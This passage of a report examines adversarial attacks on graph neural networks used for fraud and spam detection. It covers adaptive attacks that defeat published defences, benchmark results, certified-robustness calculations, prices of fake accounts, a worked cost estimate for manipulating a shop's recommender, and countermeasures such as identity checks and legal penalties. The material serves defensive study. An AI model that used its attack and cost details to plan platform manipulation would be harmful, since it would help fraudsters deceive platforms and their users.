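Gosch and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the test nodes hidden during training. They used a more flexible model, which learns how much weight to give a node's own data, its neighbours' data, and data from more distant nodes. After adversarial training, attacks on Cora-ML reduced this model's accuracy about a quarter as much as they reduced accuracy after standard training. Adversarial training can therefore work, although a model this flexible could become robust partly by giving less weight to the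 graph.

The new attack is also more realistic, because it limits the changes around each node as well as the total. Earlier studies had limited only the total. On Cora-ML, a budget of 5 per cent allowed 798 changes, all of which could involve one paper, although the average paper there has fewer than six links.

Adversarial training prepares a model for the kinds of attack included in the training. A model that has seen only altered links may do badly when an attacker adds accounts with unusual profiles. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proposes disturbing the model's internal representations during training instead of its inputs, which may make it less dependent on one type of change. Adversarial training also targets evasion, so it offers no obvious protection if the attacker has already poisoned the training graph. The gains can be large when the training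 attack matches the real one, as Heijmans and colleagues found with simulated money laundering.

### Attackers who know the defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that almost no defence for graph models had been tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the specific defence. Researchers usually attacked an ordinary graph convolutional network, then checked whether the defended model also failed on the altered graph. This tests only whether the defence withstands attacks designed for a different model.

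The team sorted 49 published defences by type, chose seven of the best known before running any experiments, and designed new attacks for each. They assumed the attacker knew the model, its parameters, the data and the defence. Many of the defences contain steps that give the attack no usable gradient, such as a filter that either keeps a link or deletes it. The team replaced those steps with smooth approximations to plan the attack, then tested the result against the original defence.

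An attack on the SVD-GCN defence favoured forged links that fitted the graph's broad patterns, because SVD-GCN would keep them. Links to well-connected nodes worked especially well. Accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24 per cent after the attack changed 2 per cent of the links. A first working attack on SVD-GCN took about three days to develop, and one on Jaccard-GCN took half an hour.

On average, measured robustness was 40 per cent lower under the adaptive attacks than under the usual ones. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network tuned with equal care. Two kept an advantage in some settings: a model that uses a smooth version of the median, and GRAND, which trains on many copies of the data with random features blanked out and rewards consistent predictions. Deleting links worked particularly well against both, perhaps because it leaves fewer genuine neighbours to outweigh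 the false ones.

These results date from an early stage of the field, come mainly from two small citation graphs, and don't cover adversarial training. The attacker in the tests also knew more than an outsider is likely to, so a defence that failed might still stop an ordinary spammer. But the results show that a defence's success against old attacks is poor evidence that it will withstand new ones.

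Practice has changed only partly since then. *RGDM* (2026) still describes attacking first and defending afterwards as the common way to test. It also tests its own defence, which adds artificial links to the graph, against an attacker who alters the graph after those links are added. Under heavy attack, the new defence still did better than the one it builds on. *GPromptShield* (2026) repeats the criticism of filters that depend on one telltale property, and describes training a detector on attack-generated links instead. Such a detector may be harder to evade than a fixed rule, but an attacker who knows the detector could also take it into account when planning the attack.

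### Attacks and defences under common conditions

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, from May 2026, compares seven attacks and eight defences on six graphs: the citation graphs Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, two Wikipedia page graphs with weak homophily, and the larger ogbn-arxiv. More than three quarters of its 453,461 training runs were used to choose each model's settings on clean data, as a company would before using a model.

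Each test had 50 targets, all of which the model had classified correctly. They were the ten with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten the model was most confident about, the ten it was least confident about, and ten chosen at random. The attacker could make between one and five changes per target.

The next table shows the percentage of targets that models misclassified after a single change and retraining. The simple attack chooses links by the nodes' degrees and features, without using a model.

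| Graph | Nettack, no defence | Nettack, GNNGuard | Simple attack, no defence | Simple attack, GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 33.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 6.9 |
| CiteSeer | 36.4 | 6.0 | 16.3 | 4.8 |
| PubMed | 34.1 | 4.4 | 9.7 | 6.5 |

Rankings of defences and attacks don't carry over from one kind of graph to another. GNNGuard was the best defence on the citation graphs, followed by GRAND, but a newer defence called RUNG was the best on the Wikipedia graphs. Among the attacks, Nettack ranked first on the citation graphs but second to last against undefended models on the Wikipedia graphs. The best attack there was FGA, a simpler method that follows the model's gradient.

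The benchmark also identifies several faults in earlier evaluations:

- Researchers usually chose targets by the model's confidence or at random, so they tested few well-connected nodes.
- They often attacked models with fixed settings. Choosing the settings properly changed one attack's success rate against one model by about 15 per cent on average.
- They rarely included a crude attack for comparison. Against defended models, the simple attack did best in 19 of 45 evasion tests, so more elaborate methods may add little once a defence is in place.

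Across the three citation graphs, even undefended models misclassified only 5 to 28 per cent of the best-connected targets, depending on the attack. The benchmark therefore suggests that defences should concentrate on nodes with few links. However, its attackers made at most five changes, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of changes needed to mislead a model usually grows in proportion to the number of links the target has.

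GNNGuard's good results need a similar qualification, because the benchmark deliberately leaves out attacks designed to get around a particular defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues re-tested GNNGuard and six other defences, and only two kept an advantage. GNNGuard was not one of them. It seems to be useful against an attacker who doesn't know it is in use.

Most of the attacks were also slow. On ogbn-arxiv, which has about 169,000 papers, only three of the seven finished within 120 hours. Their slowness reflects the research code more than the safety of large graphs, since Geisler and colleagues had already attacked single papers in a graph of 111 million.

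### Proving that a prediction can't change

A failed attack shows only that one method didn't work. A certificate covers every attack within the budget, including those nobody has thought of. The most common method is randomised smoothing, in which the model votes on many randomly altered copies of the graph:

1. Make thousands of copies of the graph and delete links, accounts or both at random from each.
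2. Run the model on every copy. The target's final class is the one that gets the most votes.
3. Calculate the smallest share of the vote that the winning class could plausibly have if there were infinitely many copies.
4. Work out how often random deletion would remove everything the attacker added. In those copies, the vote is the same as if there had been no attack.
5. Assume that every other copy votes for the wrong class. If the original class would still have more than half of the votes, the prediction is certified.

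*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026), for instance, uses 10,000 copies and a 95 per cent confidence level. If 9,700 of those copies classify Tara as honest, the true share is at least about 96.7 per cent at that confidence level.

Early certificates covered changes to existing links. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) deletes whole accounts as well as links, which extends certificates to attackers who add accounts. According to Lai, it was the first certificate against such attackers for node classification in general.

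A simplified calculation shows how large such a guarantee can be. Suppose the defence independently deletes each account except Tara's from each copy with probability 0.9, and an attacker adds six accounts. All six disappear from 0.9⁶, or 53.1 per cent, of the copies. The model still classifies Tara as honest on at least 96.7 per cent of those, which is 51.4 per cent of all copies, a majority. If the attacker adds a seventh account, the guaranteed share falls to 46.3 per cent, so the attack could change the answer.

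More deletion gives a larger guarantee but leaves the model with little of the graph. If each copy deletes 99 per cent of accounts and the vote stays as clear, the same calculation covers 65 added accounts. If Tara has five friends, she keeps none of them in 59 per cent of copies at a 90 per cent deletion rate, and in 95 per cent of copies at a 99 per cent rate. The model then has to classify her almost entirely from her own record, which removes most of the benefit of using a graph. It also has to process 10,000 graphs instead of one.

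The calculation gives a stronger guarantee against an indirect attack. If the attacker's accounts are linked only to Tara's friend Umar, and the model has two rounds of message passing, the accounts can affect her only in copies that keep Umar. With a deletion rate of 90 per cent, no number of accounts around him could overturn the vote. A certificate that also covers direct links to Tara can't take this into account.

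Another method replaces random sampling with a fixed division of the graph's links into groups. It classifies the target separately with each group and takes a vote. *AGNNCert* (2025) points out that the way the links are divided matters. An added account with three links can change three votes if links are assigned to groups individually, but only one if each account's links are kept together.

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) gives the resulting limit for poisoning. Apart from a small correction for ties, the number of changes it covers is

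(votes for the winning class − votes for the runner-up) / 2

Suppose 80 of 100 votes are for classing Tara as honest and 20 are against. The guarantee covers about 30 added accounts, because each could switch one vote and so cut the 60-vote lead by two. It holds with certainty rather than at 95 per cent confidence. But even if the vote were unanimous, the guarantee would cover only about 50 added accounts. Dividing the graph into more groups would provide more votes but leave less information in each group.

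### Certified budgets and real attackers

Guarantees of 6, 30 or 65 accounts would all cover the three attackers in the worked example. The gang attacks that Choi and colleagues tested added between 19 and 52 nodes on average, so a guarantee of 6 would fail and a guarantee of 30 would cover only some of them. The researchers who infiltrated Facebook in 2011 ran 102 accounts, and NATO StratCom COE's purchases involved more than 30,000. An attacker may not be able to get every account close to one target, but this is easier where follows don't need approval.

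A certificate for one target also assumes that the attacker spends his whole budget on that target. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) gives an operator with many accounts to protect a better guarantee by calculating how many of them the attacker could affect at once. It assumes a limit on how many accounts he can add and how many links each can have, but allows him to give the added accounts any features.

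Suppose an attacker adds ten accounts with five links each, and changing any one prediction takes direct links from seven of them. Certifying each of 100 targets separately would guarantee nothing, because the attacker has enough accounts to change any one prediction. A collective certificate also takes into account that the attacker's 50 links are enough to change at most seven predictions, so at least 93 are safe. The real calculation is harder because it also has to count indirect influence. The guarantee is useful to a platform that wants to limit total damage, but an individual user can't learn from it whether their own prediction is safe.

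A certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer will stay the same, so a fraudster the model has wrongly cleared can have one too. FRAUDAR's density limit and SybilRank's bound instead restrict how much fraud can go undetected, but they guarantee nothing about any particular account.

### When the answer ought to change

Changing enough links can change the correct answer, so a model that never changes its answer isn't always a good one. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* calls a model over-robust when it still gives the old class after the correct class has changed.

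Gosch and colleagues measured how few links this takes in their artificial graphs, where they could calculate each node's most likely class. In one set, the best possible classifier was right 68.4 per cent of the time without the links and 91.7 per cent with them. They then linked each target to nodes of the other class.

| Links added to the target | Targets whose most likely class changed |
|---|---|
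| 1 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 25.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% |
| 4 | 66.6% |
| As many as it already had | 55.4% |
| As many as it already had, plus two | 99.4% |

The last row uses the budget that Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack. If real graphs behave similarly, many published attacks may have changed the correct answer as well as the model's prediction, and some defences may have been credited for predictions that were wrong. In another set of graphs, 30.3 per cent of a graph convolutional network's measured robustness to a weak attack was over-robustness, compared with 11.4 per cent for Nettack, a stronger attack.

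Robustness doesn't have to make a model less accurate. Gosch and colleagues prove that, under their definition, the most accurate possible classifier for a newly added node is also the most robust. Mujkanovic and colleagues likewise found that the more accurate defences tended to be more robust. Smoothing loses accuracy because it deletes most of the graph. That loss therefore comes from its method of proving robustness, and a better method might avoid some of it.

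The objection is strongest for links that the target made itself. In the artificial graphs, the correct class is the most likely one for a node with those links, assuming that all links form in the ordinary way. Links added by an attacker break that assumption. If five spammers follow Tara, she may look like a typical spammer without being one, and a model that still classifies her as honest is right. If she follows the five spammers herself, the same model may be wrong to keep classifying her as honest. A detector that ignores who made each link can't be right in both cases.

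Gosch and colleagues found that label propagation reduced over-robustness from 30.3 to 20.9 per cent without reducing accuracy. This older method spreads known labels along links to other nodes, and here it starts from the model's predictions where labels are missing. It could help expose a hijacked account that keeps its honest profile but begins to deal with confirmed fraudsters. It could also make framing easier, because an attacker could link already banned accounts to an innocent user to pass on the fraud label.

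## Whether laboratory attacks carry over to deployed systems

Researchers have tested nearly all of these attacks and defences on public datasets, with an attacker who has no boss, no budget in dollars and no fear of a lawsuit. The argument that the same attacks threaten working systems has six premises:

1. The system's decision about a target depends on data from other nodes.
2. An attacker can learn enough about the graph and the model to choose effective changes.
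3. He can make those changes.
4. The changes last until the system next scores the target or retrains.
5. The platform's other signals and its human reviewers miss them.
6. The attack gains him more than it costs.

An attack works only if all six premises hold, so a platform can stop it by making any one of them false. But a premise that fails for an elaborate attack can still hold for a simple one.

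### How much the neighbours decide

Facebook has described in some detail how it uses neighbours' data. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) presents DEC, a system that looks for abusive accounts that other detectors have missed. DEC summarises the properties and behaviour of the accounts around a user, including indirect neighbours. MIT Technology Review reports that it uses over 20,000 of these summaries for each account, such as the average age of the user's friends.

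Facebook credited DEC with a 20 per cent reduction in abusive accounts over its first two years, according to VentureBeat (2019). GBC Ghana Online's *Facebook’s new AI-powered moderation tool helps catch billions of fake accounts* gives a later figure of 27 per cent for spam and scam accounts. These are the company's own estimates, but they suggest that neighbours' data determine how DEC classifies many accounts.

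Like SybilRank's designers, Facebook's engineers rely on the graph because they consider an account's surroundings in it fundamentally difficult to manipulate at scale. That is plausible for 100,000 cheap accounts, but an attacker might reach a single target with a few well-placed accounts.

Many systems also combine a graph model's output with other data, as VK does when it ranks friend suggestions. *TIES* (2020) describes a Facebook system that learns from how accounts, posts and pages interact over time. The system can identify bad accounts by itself or pass its results to existing classifiers. If it only feeds another classifier, an attacker may change its output without changing that classifier's decision.

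### What an outsider can learn

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI systems what outsiders can see and change. Only 4.1 per cent gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires. 34.6 per cent gave outsiders a way to submit inputs, whether or not they also gave them the model.

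Grosse and colleagues compared 11 black-box evasion attacks, eight of which needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. They conclude that researchers study an uncommon case, because only 4.8 per cent of survey respondents set a query limit in that range. This somewhat overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 100 queries also works where the limit is higher, and about 29 per cent of respondents allowed at least 100.

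The survey covered AI systems in general, and its findings about training data apply less well to social networks. Only 6.6 per cent of respondents said that the public could access their training data. On a social network, anyone who follows an account or likes a post adds to the data, even if they can't read the rest. The amount of data an attacker would have to alter is a bigger obstacle. In 13 of 16 poisoning studies that the survey used for comparison, the attacker altered 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, and 10 per cent of VK's accounts would be 19 million.

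Attackers may also imitate the wrong model. Bahi finds that companies seldom deploy the designs that rank highest on public leaderboards, so a surrogate based on the latest research could be a poor match for the model a company runs. Missing parts of the graph also hinder indirect attacks, since Nettack's indirect attacks needed about three quarters of the graph, even when it was tiny.

### Which changes last

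An outsider can add some kinds of link. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, report on the NATO StratCom COE purchases described earlier. They also built a program that opened accounts automatically on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X, but Facebook and Bluesky suspended such accounts immediately.

The table combines their prices for a false account with what happened to the accounts and engagement they bought in late 2025.

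| Platform | Average price of an account, in euro cents | Accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| VK | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |

The report gives two different figures for the engagement left on TikTok. On average, about half of the accounts were removed, up from 13 per cent in 2024. Sellers also took longer to deliver. About 76.5 per cent of the engagement arrived within 72 hours, down from 96 per cent. A recommender that updates daily would still have had time to process much of it.

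VK removed nearly all the accounts but left most of their engagement in place. If its models still count a deleted account's likes, banning the account does not undo the attack. The models may also ignore those likes, since a platform can leave a fake like on the public counter without using it to rank posts.

Retraining a model can also stop an attack from working. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attacks are especially impractical against detectors that keep changing. This applies to evasion attacks tuned to an earlier model, but less to false links that stay in the graph, because the new model learns from those too.

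Sellers also offer less control than most published attacks need. They sell fixed packages, such as 100 likes or 100 followers, and the buyer can choose the post but apparently not the accounts. An attack like GAFSI depends on choosing the accounts. Attackers who need particular accounts with particular histories have to run those accounts themselves.

### Getting past everything else

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including attempts to learn the rules by sending many trial messages. Every layer combines machine learning with other methods, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The system uses several layers to reach a decision and doesn't decide immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which action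 led to detection.

If three layers each miss 30 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 2.7 per cent of attacks get past all three. But every layer may miss a hijacked account with ten years of ordinary history, so the figure for such accounts could be closer to 30 per cent. The WeChat Pay fraudsters who built up normal payment records were trying to make all the layers fail together in this way.

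Human reviewers are a further check, but they can judge only what they can see. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) points out that people can label an account as abusive for DEC's training only if the effects of the abuse are observable. A scam message is easy to label, but forty-one accounts that each looked at a kettle and then a mug have sent no messages for a reviewer to judge.

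User reports don't fill this gap. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported some of the false accounts that had delivered their purchases, no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days, and X removed 2.5 per cent. X had already caught most of the false accounts by itself, so the reported ones were probably harder cases.

### The sceptics' case

Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that real attackers use the methods in most academic papers. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or adversarial examples (inputs computed to mislead a model). They also examined data from a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A small sample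 of the rest used tricks known for decades.

The team also reviewed 1,549 papers from leading security conferences. Of the 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. Researchers usually count queries instead, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise.

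The critique is still made in neighbouring fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that watch network traffic for intruders, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. However, it cites Apruzzese's earlier work for this claim and reports no new search for incidents.

A lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. An attacker who uses a surrogate model to choose ten accounts to follow leaves the same links as someone who picked those accounts by guessing, and only his own computer would show the difference. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the problem, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

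An attacker can exploit a graph without computing anything. People who buy citations on Google Scholar need to know only which papers they want to promote. The complaint behind CVE-2023-29218 concerned groups of accounts that block and report the same person. Faking co-visits takes only a list of popular products. In experiments, random false profiles roughly doubled an unpopular item's exposure. The sceptics have good reason to doubt that anyone runs Nettack against a bank, but that doesn't show that a bank's graph is safe.

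Crude methods are easier to detect, as the mass-produced accounts at Tuenti were, and they have less effect on distant targets, where the choice of accounts matters most. Language models may weaken the claim that real attackers guess, since AGAS planned a campaign in about 24 minutes without needing an expert to run it.

### What an attack would cost

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports a year of prices for SMS verification, the text-message code that most platforms require to open an account. Sellers use banks of SIM cards to receive these codes for false accounts. A verification costs $0.12 on average for Amazon, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and about $1 for WhatsApp.

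These prices allow a rough estimate for a seller who wants a shop to recommend his mug. It uses the results for AgentSA, which raised the share of users who saw an unpopular item in their top ten from 0.24 to 1.42 per cent on a graph-based recommender. The estimate assumes that

- the shop has 100,000 genuine customers, and the attack works as well there as it did on a small public dataset of film ratings
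- the seller needs between 0.5 and 3 false accounts for every 100 genuine ones, which is the range that Nguyen and colleagues tested with their own attack (they don't give the number for AgentSA)
- each verification costs $0.12 and works between 21 and 90 per cent of the time, the rates that the Cambridge team found with two suppliers of American Facebook accounts
- 2 per cent of the extra people who see the mug buy it, at a profit of $10 each
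- labour, computing and internet connections are free, the shop removes none of the accounts, and it counts ratings from people who haven't bought anything.

A working account then costs between $0.13 and $0.57, and the total is as follows:

| Share of verifications that work | 500 accounts | 3,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $67 | $400 |
| 21% | $286 | $1,714 |

The attack shows the mug to another 1,180 customers, which produces about 24 sales and a profit of $236. It covers its cost in only one of the four cases, and then by less than $170. The size of the shop doesn't change whether the attack is profitable, because the cost and the gain both grow with the number of customers. The value of the product matters much more, and at a profit of $100 per sale, the attack is profitable in every case.

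A narrower attack gives a better return. In the earlier example, 41 accounts, which would cost between $5 and $23, were enough to put the mug on the kettle's page. If another 1,000 people open that page and 2 per cent of them buy the mug, the seller makes $200.

The accounts needed for attacks through friendships are almost free. At the 2025 price, accounts for the 102 bots that infiltrated Facebook in 2011 would cost about €9. Most of the expense would come from getting them past today's checks and running them for eight weeks, and no price list includes those costs.

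The market for fake engagement is some evidence that buyers expect a return. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues traced 681 payments, worth about $265,000, to one seller over roughly two years. But customers may be paying to impress people who look at engagement counts, and the payments aren't evidence that anyone's recommendations changed.

### Raising the price without changing the model

Identity checks have the clearest link to price. In the Cambridge data, verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, compared with $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. At the Japanese price, the seller's 500 accounts would cost at least $2,465, and the attack would lose money.

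The difference protects Japanese users only if the country of registration matters. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election, and few people will notice. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so an operator needs local numbers. This may help explain why accounts on those platforms cost more. Before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15 per cent on WhatsApp and 12 per cent on Telegram. After Russia banned registrations on behalf of third parties, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling those of other countries.

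Checks on existing accounts are meant to prevent hijacking. Practitioners interviewed for a report published by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, say that verification and multi-factor login can dramatically reduce unauthorised access but cause genuine users some inconvenience. The report's summary gives no figure for the reduction.

A platform can also limit how many friend requests new accounts send. The bots of 2011 sent 8,570 requests in eight weeks, or about 84 each. A limit of five a week per account would have cut the total to 4,080 at most, and the operator would have needed more than twice as many bots to send all 8,570. Few genuine newcomers would send so many requests to strangers, but the limit would block some people who add all their old classmates in one evening.

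Platforms could also wait before counting new links. The removals in the table suggest that if platforms had ignored the purchased accounts for five weeks, about half would never have affected a model. The share would have been 82 per cent on X but only 4 per cent on TikTok, because waiting helps only if the platform uses the time to find false accounts. A delay could also make recommendations worse by leaving out recent contacts, which Snapchat concentrated on to improve its friend recommendations.

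Hiding scores makes it harder for an attacker to learn from his failures, though a seller can still open the kettle's page and see whether his mug is there. Appeals shorten the harm to someone who has been framed. If a review restores Tara's account in a day instead of a month, the attacker has to frame her about 30 times to keep her offline for as long. Neither measure has a published effect on graph attacks comparable to the price data.

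Requiring a purchase before a rating or a visit counts could do more than any of these. If each purchase costs the seller $5 in fees and postage, 500 accounts would cost him another $2,500. Using just the 41 accounts on the kettle's page would cost $205 more, turning his $200 into a small loss. But the shop would lose the information from genuine browsing, which is most of what its visitors do.

### Legal penalties

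The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a rule against fake reviews since 21 October 2024. The rule also generally forbids companies to buy or sell fake signs of influence, such as followers or views from bots (Mondaq, *FTC Warns Companies Of Potential Violations Of The Consumer Review Rule*). The penalty can be up to $53,088 per violation. Even a one in 300 chance of a single maximum penalty would cancel the mug seller's best-case profit.

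The actual chance is hard to estimate because the FTC has rarely used the rule. It sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes the first cases: a proposed settlement in April 2026 with the makers of the supplement TruHeight, and a complaint in May against Premium Home Service, which advertised fictitious repair businesses. Both cases involve fake reviews, and the TruHeight case also involves false social media profiles that praised the product. Neither concerns an attempt to manipulate a recommender, although the rule could cover the false followers or reviews used in one.

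The FTC had acted against sellers before the rule existed. According to Al Bayan's *سوق الشعبية الوهمية.. 58 ألف عملية شراء لمتابعين مزيفين* (2026), the company Devumi filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers before a settlement barred it and its owner from the business. Other sellers have taken its place, and they are hard to trace. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid ten suppliers in cryptocurrency and could follow only four of the payments to the end.

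The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks from false accounts, and it lets users contest platforms' decisions against them. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could pay for a blue check mark that looked like proof of identity. The Act gives platforms a reason to make attacks more expensive, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that manipulation remained cheap and widely available. Removals have risen sharply since 2024, but their experiment can't show whether the Act contributed.

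### What companies don't publish

Platforms mostly report removals. TikTok said it had removed about 500 million fake accounts in a year, according to Al Bayan, and Facebook credits DEC with helping to stop more than 6.5 billion. These totals rise when a platform detects more fakes or when more people try to register them. They don't show how many fake accounts remain, or whether those accounts changed the results for other users.

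Some platforms publish less than that. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues finished their experiment, X's latest report covered 2024, and Meta gave no figures for Instagram. TikTok was the only company that agreed to discuss the findings. It removed the fake activity from the posts the researchers showed it, but not from the others.

None of these companies has published a test in which its own staff attacked a live graph model through other accounts and measured the change in a target's score. A company could run such a test safely by using test accounts as targets, and the results would settle most of the six premises for that system. Publishing them would also help fraudsters learn which attacks work.
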